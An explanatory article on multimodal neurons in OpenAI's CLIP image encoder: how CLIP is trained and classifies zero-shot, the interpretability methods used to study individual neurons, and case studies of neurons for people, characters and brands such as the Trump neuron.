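# Multimodal neurons in CLIP and their responses to text and images

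## How CLIP works and what a multimodal neuron is

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that takes a picture and a phrase and returns a number measuring how well they match. OpenAI trained it on images from the internet and the text that appeared alongside them, and announced it in January 2021. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) describes CLIP's image encoders, the parts that process pictures, as foundational components of numerous large vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in prose.

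Two months after CLIP was announced, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some individual units inside CLIP respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing, or an image of its written name. They borrowed the term "multimodal neuron" from neuroscience, where a 2005 study had found human brain cells with a similar property. Interpreting the finding requires knowing what CLIP computes and which part of that computation counts as a neuron.

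### Training on pairs of images and captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Each list is an embedding, a vector in a space of several hundred dimensions. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions.

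Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and assembled 400 million image–text pairs to train it. Nobody labelled the pictures by hand, which saved a lot of work. ImageNet, the labelled photo collection behind most earlier vision models, took over 25,000 workers to build, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *CLIP*.

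At each training step the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs, where $N$ is 32,768. The encoders produce image embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$, and the training code compares every image with every text by cosine similarity:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

This is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The result is a square table with about a billion entries, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, rewards a high diagonal and low values everywhere else:

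$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The factor $\alpha$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. It is the inverse of the temperature, and the model learns it along with its other parameters, up to a cap of 100.

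A batch of three invented pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the similarities are as follows, and $\alpha$ is 10.

| | "our dog at the beach" | "pizza night" | "spider in the shed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of a pizza | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a spider | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the spider photo's row by 10 gives 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5, whose exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 12.18. The correct caption gets a probability of 12.18/24.05 = 0.51, for a loss of −log 0.51 = 0.68. The correct captions for the dog and pizza photos get probabilities of 0.67 and 0.88. The average loss over the three rows is 0.40. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.39, so the overall loss, the average of the two, is about 0.40, compared with 1.10 for random guessing among three options.

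The next update pulls the spider photo toward its own caption and pushes it away from the other two. The push is stronger for wrong captions to which the model gives a higher probability, so it is stronger for the dog caption (0.31) than for the pizza caption (0.19).

Batch size affects what the model has to learn. With three pairs, telling animals from food is almost enough to match each image to its caption. A batch of 32,768 captions will include many about dogs and quite possibly several about superheroes, so an encoder that registers only "dog" or "man in a costume" will give some of the probability to similar but wrong captions.

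### Zero-shot classification

After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories that nobody chose in advance. The user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and the picture goes to the category whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with its own:

$$\hat{c}(I)=\arg\max_{c}\; s\big(I,\ \text{"a photo of a } c\text{"}\big)$$

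CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means it needs no labelled examples from the task. A user adds a category by typing a phrase, and the text encoder in effect converts the phrase into weights for a new linear classifier. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has one fixed output for each of its 1,000 categories, so adding another requires collecting data and training again.

OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard vision network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. But CLIP was only slightly better than chance at counting the objects in an image or estimating the distance to the nearest car. Its accuracy could also depend on how the user worded the phrases.

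### Where the neurons are

Radford and colleagues built image encoders of two designs, and the word "neuron" refers to something different in each.

The first design is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined, but concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up about fourfold. On the largest models, they had trouble with feature visualization, a technique that synthesizes an image to excite a chosen neuron.

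Most of the named neurons sit in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) reports that the model takes in a picture of 288 by 288 pixels and that this layer has 2,560 channels, each a map of 9 by 9 positions. Each channel is one neuron. Its 81 values record how strongly its pattern is present at each place in the picture, so the same neuron can respond to a face in the corner or in the middle. Researchers have to reduce this map to a single activation per image. Bocini takes the largest of the 81 values, while Hough, Liu and Ryan take the average in *clip enrichment circuits*, a study of a smaller CLIP model. The choice matters for a small object, which can produce a high maximum but barely change the average.

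CLIP itself collapses the maps in a third way, by attention pooling. Write $x_i$ for the 2,560 channel values at position $i$, and $\bar{x}$ for their average over all 81 positions. Leaving out the position information and the division into 40 parallel heads, the calculation that Goh and colleagues give is

$$A_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\big((W_q\bar{x})\cdot(W_k x_i)\big),\qquad y=W_oW_v\sum_{i=1}^{81}A_i x_i$$

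Here the $W$'s are learned matrices. The average of the whole picture acts as a query, and each position gets a weight $A_i$ according to how well it matches that query. The weights sum to 1. The weighted sum then passes through a final projection to give $y$, the 640-number image embedding. Attention pooling allows one small region to count for more than the background around it, whereas a plain ResNet weights all positions equally.

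The last two matrices are the same for every picture. In this simplified form, then, each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the embedding, in proportion to its weighted activation. Goh and colleagues go a step further and ignore the spatial layout altogether, which turns the match between a picture and a text into

$$\mathrm{logit}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

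where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neuron activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a single matrix. Fix the text, and $W x_{\text{text}}$ assigns a weight to every neuron, saying how much that neuron's activity counts for or against the phrase. They concede that the approximation is somewhat extreme. Its use is that it ties single neurons directly to zero-shot classification.

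The second design is the vision transformer, which *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes in detail. The network cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a vector. The ViT-B/32 model uses 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The network also adds a vector called the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture and collects a summary. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-B/32. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear projection turns the class token into the image embedding.

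A neuron in this design is one unit inside an MLP, and its activation is its value after the non-linear function that follows the MLP's first set of weights. It has a separate activation for each patch and for the class token. A channel in RN50x4's last convolutional layer is one pooling step away from the embedding, whereas a transformer neuron affects the output mostly through the attention heads of later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues found that its direct contribution to the output is negligible. Results about neurons in one design therefore may not apply to the other.

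### What makes a neuron multimodal

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. The multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues describe are all in the image encoder, which receives only pixels. When they say a neuron responds to text, they mean text in the picture, such as black letters on a white background or a shop sign in a street scene. The text encoder is not involved. The image encoder learned to read to some extent as a by-product of learning to match images with captions.

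They acknowledge that the agreement between the two encoders is also a kind of multimodality, perhaps comparable to a brain cell that responds to a spoken name, but they consider it less interesting because training rewards it directly. Other researchers have since defined multimodal neurons differently. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a multi-modal neuron is a unit that responds to both pieces of an image and pieces of typed text, in a model that takes in the two together.

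Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov came across the first example while looking through the images that most strongly activated each neuron. The neuron, unit 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, responds to Spider-Man, both in photographs of someone in the costume and in comic-book drawings. It also responds to photographs of real spiders, spider-themed icons, and an image of the word "spider". In its account of the discovery, OpenAI remarked on how closely the neuron resembles the "Halle Berry" neuron known from human patients.

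The things this neuron responds to share a name and associations more than an appearance. A man in a red and blue suit looks little like a garden spider, and neither looks like the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues report that the neuron also responds to Peter Parker, Spider-Man's secret identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. They therefore prefer to think of such neurons as visual versions of a topic, responding to things that tend to be mentioned together in text.

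For contrast, Goh and colleagues show unit 483 of InceptionV1, an older network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories. This unit detects people. It responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces, and not to text. The pairing illustrates the difference well, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the InceptionV1 unit detects people in general while the CLIP unit detects a particular character. The two networks also differ in training data and training task. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

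Multimodal neurons appear in more than one CLIP model. Hough, Liu and Ryan found similar units in the smaller RN50, whose last layer has 2,048 channels, including units for "Trump", "Buddha" and "hat". They also tried to find where the network combines the different forms of a concept. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the last block might form a "Trump" unit by adding a detector for the name to a detector for the face. They found only a few units that combined two separate features this way. In around 86 percent of channels, over 90 percent of the input to the final layer came straight from the previous block. This suggests that most of these features form before the last block, though the method is somewhat uncertain.

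### Why such neurons form

Goh and colleagues trace multimodal neurons to the captions used in training. Networks trained only on text are known to develop features for topics, because words on the same topic occur in similar contexts, and CLIP's text encoder would be expected to do the same. But these features only help match captions to images if the image encoder has corresponding ones. Either the text encoder loses its topic features, or the image encoder develops visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues call the second outcome "inverse grounding". Researchers often hope to ground language models by training them on images as well, so that words are connected to the world. In CLIP the influence also runs the other way, and training with language makes the image encoder's features more abstract.

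The content of real captions makes this plausible. Someone who captions a photograph of a stadium will mention the sport and perhaps the players, and a picture of a politician at a microphone usually comes with the politician's name. Edges and textures alone would help a model little in matching such captions to their images. There is some further evidence that CLIP groups images by meaning. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues, who found CLIP features for concepts such as death and music that were each activated by images that did not look alike. Still, inverse grounding is an interpretation of what Goh and colleagues saw. Testing it would require training a second encoder on the same pictures without the captions.

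CLIP's developers had earlier trained a version to predict the text word by word from the image. In their one informal comparison, Goh and colleagues judged that version's features to be "pretty similar" to CLIP's. If that is right, learning from captions in some form may be enough to produce multimodal neurons, and the contrastive loss is not what produces them. The inverse-grounding argument still applies with a small change, since a model that has to produce the words "Peter Parker" from pixels also needs an internal signal for the character.

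OpenAI had dropped caption prediction because, in its small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given zero-shot performance on ImageNet. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, later matched the two methods for data, computation and model size, and found that captioning produced encoders about as good at classification and better at tasks that combine vision with language. *OpenVision 2* (2025) trains its encoders on captioning alone and disputes that contrastive learning is necessary. But both papers compare how well whole encoders perform, so the evidence that caption-trained models contain the same kinds of neurons still comes mainly from the one early look by Goh and colleagues.

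## How researchers find out what a neuron responds to and what it does

Researchers infer what a CLIP neuron responds to, such as Spider-Man for unit 244, from the images that raise its activation, and they infer its role from how that activation affects the output. Goh and colleagues chose names for the neurons by looking at hundreds of activating images and at images synthesized to excite each neuron. OpenAI published much of this evidence for RN50x4 in Microscope, an online catalogue with an entry for every neuron, so outsiders can check the names.

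### Ranking real images

To find the images that activate a neuron most, a researcher runs a large collection through the image encoder, records the neuron's activation for each image and sorts the images by activation. The top results are real photographs and drawings, which can be very different from one another. For unit 244, they included both comic-book drawings and photographs of real spiders.

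The ranking shows what accompanies a high activation, which may not be what causes it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curved lines. Many of the images that activate it most show clocks, and someone who saw only those might well call it a clock detector. The activation is a single number, so researchers can't tell from it which part of the picture produced it.

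Even a neuron that responds to nothing in particular has top-ranked images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises this objection to automatic methods that describe neurons from their top images, since those activations may be no higher than the neuron's average. People can be overconfident too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a common test in which participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it. In one trial, the weak examples made it obvious that the neuron was not a corn detector, which was enough to choose correctly even though it was hard to say what the neuron did detect.

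### Feature visualization

Feature visualization synthesizes an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, the method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a(x)-R(x)\big]$$

where $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without some such constraint, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. One remedy penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still work after small changes. A newer method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves.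 As *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes it, MACO holds the strength of each wave fixed and adjusts only its phase.

Unlike ranking, optimization tends to produce what raises the activation and leave out what merely accompanies it. For the curve detector, it produces curves rather than clocks. But the method shows only the extreme of the neuron's range, and a strong constraint on the image brings back some of ranking's problem. If a generative model keeps the image realistic, it is hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generative model.

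A network may also process synthetic images differently from real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, whose correct classes are known. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic crocodile were no closer to those for crocodile photographs than to those for flowers, dogs or pizza. The synthetic image therefore reached a high score by a largely different route. Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. That matters mainly to someone auditing a model that somebody else trained. The crocodile result is more relevant here because it concerns an unmodified network, though they did not test CLIP.

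In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), images synthesized to activate the same neuron varied drastically from one method to another and often collapsed into textures. A visualization is much more convincing when real images that activate the neuron show the same thing.

### Faceted feature visualization

When a neuron responds to a face, a logo and a word, ordinary feature visualization tends to show only one of these facets or mix them into a nonsensical image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sorted real images of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimization from each average instead of from noise. For a "bell pepper" neuron, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimized several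 images at once and rewarded differences between them, but this sometimes added unrelated details such as eyes.

Goh and colleagues developed a method that lets the researcher choose the facet. They collect images on a theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe to tell them from generic natural images, using activations in the lower layers of the network. Then they look for the image that maximizes

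$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- $g(x)$ is the list of activations that the image produces in the lower layer.
- $f$ is the rest of the calculation, from that layer up to the chosen neuron. So $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's activation, which ordinary feature visualization also maximizes.
- $w$ holds the probe's weights, which are positive for lower-layer features typical of the theme and negative for features typical of other images.
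- $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how much the neuron's activation would rise for a small increase in each lower-layer feature.
- $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Here the product estimates how much each feature is contributing to the neuron's activation.

The second term is therefore large when the features that drive the neuron are also typical of the theme. A simpler objective, $f(g(x))+w^{\top}g(x)$, would increase with any feature typical of the theme, even one that didn't affect the neuron. Suppose a happiness neuron responds equally to smiles and to lettering such as "joy", but not to beards. The invented numbers below show how much each objective would rise if the image gained one unit of each feature, assuming the effects on the neuron stay constant.

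| | Smile | Beard | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the neuron, $\nabla f$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight in the face probe, $w$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gain under the simpler objective | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain under the faceted objective | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler objective rewards the optimizer for drawing a beard, but under the faceted one it draws only the smile. Goh and colleagues believe this filtering explains why the faceted objective gave far better pictures, but they report no separate test of that explanation.

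The researchers used facets for text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes, nature and poses. They had to choose each facet and collect images for it, so the method won't reveal responses to kinds of input that nobody anticipated. The facet term also steers the optimization toward the theme, so the resulting image doesn't reliably show how much more the neuron responds to that facet than to others.

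### Words rendered as images

To test a neuron's response to text more directly, researchers turn a list of English words into pictures, with black letters on a white background, and feed them to the image encoder. They then rank the words by how strongly each one activates the neuron. A neuron for the color yellow, for instance, responds to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

A list of words ranked by how strongly they activate a neuron can only contain words that the researcher tried, and it doesn't show how the neuron responds to photographs. A word can also rank high because of its spelling rather than its meaning. Goh and colleagues found an "-ing" neuron whose activation seems to depend roughly on how many letters must change to turn the word in the picture into the target string. High-ranking words for such a neuron look alike but have little connection in meaning.

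### Conditional probability plots

A neuron's activation usually falls between the extremes of its range, and its weaker responses may have a different cause from its strongest ones. Conditional probability plots cover the whole range. Goh and colleagues adapted them from the work on curve detectors, for which Cammarata had sorted over 800 images by hand.

Researchers divide the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals. For each interval, they draw a fixed number of images from a validation set, which resembles the training data but was not used to train the model. They have to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. A person then sorts the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron, so that their expectations don't influence the labels. The resulting plot shows the share of each category at each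 level of activation. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images, including about 650 for a Donald Trump neuron and over 400 for a neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana".

The horizontal axis shows activation in standard deviations from zero, because the raw scale of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Activations of 30 standard deviations do occur, though far less often than weak ones. They would essentially never occur if activations followed a bell curve, which has much thinner tails than the actual distribution.

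The plots also include negative values, taken before the ReLU step replaces them with zero. Cammarata found that these values are often interpretable, with the most inhibiting images in some abstract sense the opposite of the neuron's subject. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, argue that such inhibition is a common and neglected part of what neurons encode. For example, a network can recognize an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. Images that maximize the activation leave out those snouts, so Hesse and colleagues suggest also synthesizing images that minimize the activation.

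A conditional probability plot shows precision, the share of strongly activating images that belong to a category, but not recall, the share of all images in the category that activate the neuron strongly. For example, if 1,000 of ten million images show spiders, and a neuron responds strongly to 100 of those and to five other images, its precision at that level is 95 percent. The other 900 spider images produce activations near zero, as do nine million unrelated images. If the researcher draws 50 images from that interval, the chance that any of them shows a spider is about half a percent, so the plot would look almost perfect even though the neuron misses 90 percent of the spider images.

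Cammarata and colleagues ran into this problem with their curve detector. Most of the images they classed as curves appeared to fall where the neuron was weak or inactive, partly because those cases are so numerous that a few labelling mistakes there outweigh everything else, so they did not report recall. Instead, they weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's average output.

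Researchers can also start from a category and measure how the neuron responds to pictures of it. For the Trump neuron, Goh and colleagues used an image search to find photographs of various public figures giving speeches and measured the neuron's response to each person. This method can find pictures in the category that the neuron doesn't respond to, but the pictures a search engine returns may not be typical of the category.

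### From neurons to ImageNet classes

These methods show what activates a neuron, but the network may make little use of that activation. Geirhos and colleagues found that 156 channels in an ordinary ResNet-50, or 0.69 percent of the total, stayed at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. The feature visualizations for these channels looked as normal as any others. To find out what a neuron does, researchers have to follow its activation forward to the output.

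Goh and colleagues began with a linear probe for ImageNet. The probe scores each of the 1,000 classes with a weighted sum of neuron activations, and learns the weights from labelled images. They made it sparse by pushing most of the weights to zero during training, until each class used about three neurons on average. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the five highest scores, was 56.4 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. That is still poor next to the roughly 80 percent reached by the version of AlexNet, a 2012 design, that Nguyen and colleagues used. Being able to read all the weights justifies the loss in accuracy.

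The ImageNet classes that each neuron counts toward form sensible groups. A bird neuron counts toward bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a string-instrument neuron toward violin, banjo and guitar. A less conventional group contains classes related to water. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and the neurons roughly reproduce parts of that hierarchy. Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. A more modest explanation is that CLIP learned from English captions, and people who write captions already group things this way.

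### From neurons to captions

The probe's weights come from extra training on labelled images, so they show how someone could use the neurons. In zero-shot classification, CLIP has to get its weights from the caption. Researchers can estimate these caption-based weights with the attention pooling formula given earlier.

Suppose that the neurons have the same activations, $x_{\text{img}}$, at all 81 positions in the picture. The attention weights $A_i$ sum to 1, so the weighted sum is just $x_{\text{img}}$ again, whatever the individual weights are:

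$$y=W_oW_v\sum_i A_i x_i=W_oW_v\,x_{\text{img}}$$

The dot product of this image embedding with the text embedding $x_{\text{text}}$ is

$$y^{\top}x_{\text{text}}=x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}},\qquad W=(W_oW_v)^{\top}$$

Dividing this by the lengths of $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{text}}$ gives the approximate logit stated earlier. An exact cosine similarity would divide by the length of $y$ instead of $x_{\text{img}}$. The substitution doesn't change which caption scores highest for a given picture, because it changes every caption's score by the same factor. The product $x_{\text{img}}^{\top}Wx_{\text{text}}$ is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the neurons when the text is fixed and in the text when the neurons are fixed.

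Fixing the text gives caption attribution: each neuron's contribution to the match is its weight in $Wx_{\text{text}}$ times its activation. If the caption "a spider" gave a weight of 0.5 to unit 244 and −0.4 to a food neuron, a picture that activated them at 6 and 2 would get 3.0 from the first and −0.8 from the second. (These numbers are invented.)

Researchers can also pick a single neuron and search for the text it supports most. Goh and colleagues do this by hill climbing, which means changing a text and keeping the changes that raise the score. For a neuron that responds to imprisonment, the results included the words "guilty", "corrections" and "inmate" in otherwise garbled strings. The garbling resembles the noise in unconstrained feature visualization, since nothing in the score requires a grammatical sentence. Goh and colleagues chose their published examples from a set of 28, so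 these are probably clearer than average.

The assumption that all positions are alike is the weak point. In a real photograph, a spider may occupy one corner, and the attention weights determine how much that corner contributes. Those weights depend on the rest of the picture, so the same neuron, firing at the same strength, can have different effects in two photographs.

Goh and colleagues therefore checked their attributions for emotion words by intervening in the model. They gave it a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight for a word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the output in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because a blank image is nearly uniform, which is close to the one case where the approximation holds. The check also covered only the top neuron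 for each word.

### The same problem in transformers

A neuron in a vision transformer has almost no direct effect on the embedding, so a single matrix like $W$ is not enough. Gandelsman and colleagues follow the neuron's signal through the attention heads of all later layers. They call the total the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ it is

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,a_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

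Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image. It multiplies $w$, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to its patch, by the head's matrix $W_{VO}$ and the final projection $P$. Unlike the approximation for RN50x4, this expression keeps the attention weights for each position.

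Researchers can also switch neurons off and see what changes. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on layer 9 of ViT-B/32. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in the layer with their averages, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 52.3 percent. When they replaced the neurons' second-order effects with their averages in the final embedding, it dropped to 29.6 percent. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for missing neurons. No later layer can compensate for a change made in the final embedding. The 29.6 percent figure therefore reflects how much information passes through the second-order effects, while 52.3 percent is closer to the accuracy the model would have if the neurons failed.

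Each neuron's second-order effect mattered for fewer than 2 percent of images, and for those images it pointed in roughly the same direction in the embedding space. Text embeddings lie in that space too, so Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm to choose a few from a large pool and described the direction as a weighted sum of them. For one neuron, the top entries from a pool of 30,000 common words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Choosing from a fixed pool avoids the garbled strings that hill climbing produces, but the description can only use words or phrases in the pool.

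## Neurons for people, fictional characters and brands

Goh and colleagues report that CLIP's image encoder uses significant capacity to represent public and historical figures, especially those who provoke strong feelings, which fits with how often captions name them. The team found neurons for individual people, fictional universes and brands in the last convolutional layer, and grouped these neurons into families by hand.

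### Faces, symbols and names

The Jesus neuron responds to paintings of Jesus, to crosses and crowns of thorns, and to his written name. Its feature visualization shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. Because no photograph of Jesus exists, the neuron's response to images must depend on how artists conventionally depict him and on Christian symbols, rather than on his real face.

The Hitler neuron responds to Hitler's face and body, Nazi symbols and historical documents. Its visualization shows swastikas and a figure who seems to be giving the Nazi salute. The neuron also responds to German food. Since such food rarely appears in pictures of Hitler, CLIP probably learned the association from captions, which are likely to mention Germany in both cases.

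A neuron for a fictional character can respond to a costume the way a neuron for a real person responds to a face, as the Spider-Man neuron does. Other neurons, such as the Star Wars neuron, represent the characters and concepts of a whole fictional universe. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her face, among other things related to the show.

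Goh and colleagues show neurons for Lego, Disney, Pokémon and Minecraft, among others. Several of these could count as either brands or fictional universes, so the division between the two families is partly a choice of label. Goh and colleagues liken brand neurons to person neurons, with a brand's identity in place of a person's. However, they published no case study of a brand neuron, and logos make these neurons harder to interpret than person neurons. The Lego logo consists of the word "Lego", so a neuron that responds to it may be responding only to the text. A picture of loose bricks with no lettering would be a better test of whether the neuron also responds to the product.

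Some evidence suggests that the image encoder organizes brand names by meaning. Goh and colleagues took the activations for pictures of words, subtracted the average over many words, and looked for the words whose remaining activations were most alike. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo", "Playstation", "Sega" and "Microsoft", all names from the same market. But they also included "box" and "Lightbox", so spelling still had some influence.

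### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues studied one person neuron in detail, unit 89 of RN50x4. It responds strongly to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and to political material such as "Make America Great Again" hats and references to "The Wall".

In a set of about 650 images that Cammarata labelled by hand, over 90 percent of those that activated the Trump neuron by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as his vice president, Mike Pence, and his former strategist, Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly.

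The researchers searched for images of eleven public figures using the phrase "X giving a speech at a microphone". This kept the setting roughly constant, so a microphone or lectern alone couldn't explain a difference between two people. They removed photographs that didn't show the person's face clearly and took the median activation for each name. Their chart lists, in order, Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King Jr., Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Bannon, Pence and Trump.

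Clinton ran against Trump in 2016, yet she comes closer to him on this chart than Cruz does, even though Cruz is a senator from Trump's own party. The neuron therefore seems to track how often people come up together with Trump rather than whether they agree with him. Some of the effect may come from text, though. A photograph of Pence at a rally can include a sign with Trump's name, and a check for clear faces wouldn't exclude that photograph.

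Goh and colleagues describe the Trump neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". With a high activation threshold, a detector based on the neuron would pick out almost nothing but Trump. Lowering the threshold would add his associates, and then politics more broadly. The researchers presume that face recognition models also contain person neurons, but those probably wouldn't respond to a slogan or a hat.

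The neuron's most negative activations came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. While labelling the images, the researchers were surprised that those related to Black and gay rights consistently produced strong negative values. Only four images in the set fell into that category, so as a further test they searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each, without looking at the activations first.

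These images reliably produced values between roughly −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King scored −4 or lower. Broader symbols had less effect; a picture of several Black teenagers raising their fists, for example, scored −2.5. The researchers chose the images blind, so they couldn't have picked only the ones that fitted, which makes twenty images fairly convincing. But they report no comparable search for other causes, such as gun rights, so it isn't clear how much of the inhibition is specific to these two causes.

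The negative values are also easy to over-interpret, because the ReLU step turns both −5 and −1 into zero. Inhibition can still matter when a picture also contains something that excites the neuron. For example, a rainbow flag next to Trump's face might lower an activation that would otherwise be strongly positive.

Bocini later tested the same Trump neuron on a new set of images. Its average activation was 8.36 within-group standard deviations higher for pictures of Trump than for other pictures, so the two groups hardly overlapped. This confirms the original finding, but the Trump neuron wasn't unusual, because all ten neurons Bocini selected, including one for puppies, separated their subjects from other images almost perfectly.

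Bocini also changed the neuron's activation while the model processed pictures of Trump, setting it to zero in one run and doubling it in another. On average, the image embedding moved by roughly 30 percent of its length, a large effect for one of 2,560 channels. Among the ten neurons, only the fashion-model neuron had a larger effect. Because the measure records how far the embedding moved but not in which direction, it shows that the neuron affects the output, but not that the picture became a worse match for Trump's name.

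Bocini also optimized synthetic images to excite the neuron, with fewer constraints than ordinary feature visualization, and asked people to name what they saw. Participants recognized Trump in about 65 percent of photographs that Bocini had degraded with noise, shuffled pieces or small adversarial changes. They recognized him in none of the synthetic images, although these activated the neuron more than any photograph did. Pictures of Trump therefore produce the highest activations only among images that people make and post, while abstract patterns produce the highest activations across all possible arrangements of pixels.

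### Which people get a neuron

Different CLIP models have neurons for different people. Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every model. They think that whether a person gets a neuron is partly random, but more likely if the person appears often in the training data and provokes strong reactions. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, when Trump was president. Goh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on data from 2016 would probably have had a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. In the models they examined, some neurons responded weakly to her but more strongly to something else.

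Olah gave much the same account in a November 2024 podcast interview. According to Fox Business' *AI developers discover 'Donald Trump neuron', expert says*, he recalled finding a Trump neuron in every network the team looked at and said Trump was "a very hot topic at that time". The Daily Dot added that some of the models might have had neurons for Obama and Clinton.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey of neuron families covered four models, which OpenAI trained on the same images and captions. The shared data can't explain why one model has a neuron for a given person and another doesn't, so size, design or random starting values must account for the difference. All four models have a Trump neuron, but they all learned from the same snapshot of the internet. Goh and colleagues didn't publish how often each person's name occurs in the captions. A proper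 test would compare those frequencies with the neurons that form in many models, including some trained on data from other years.

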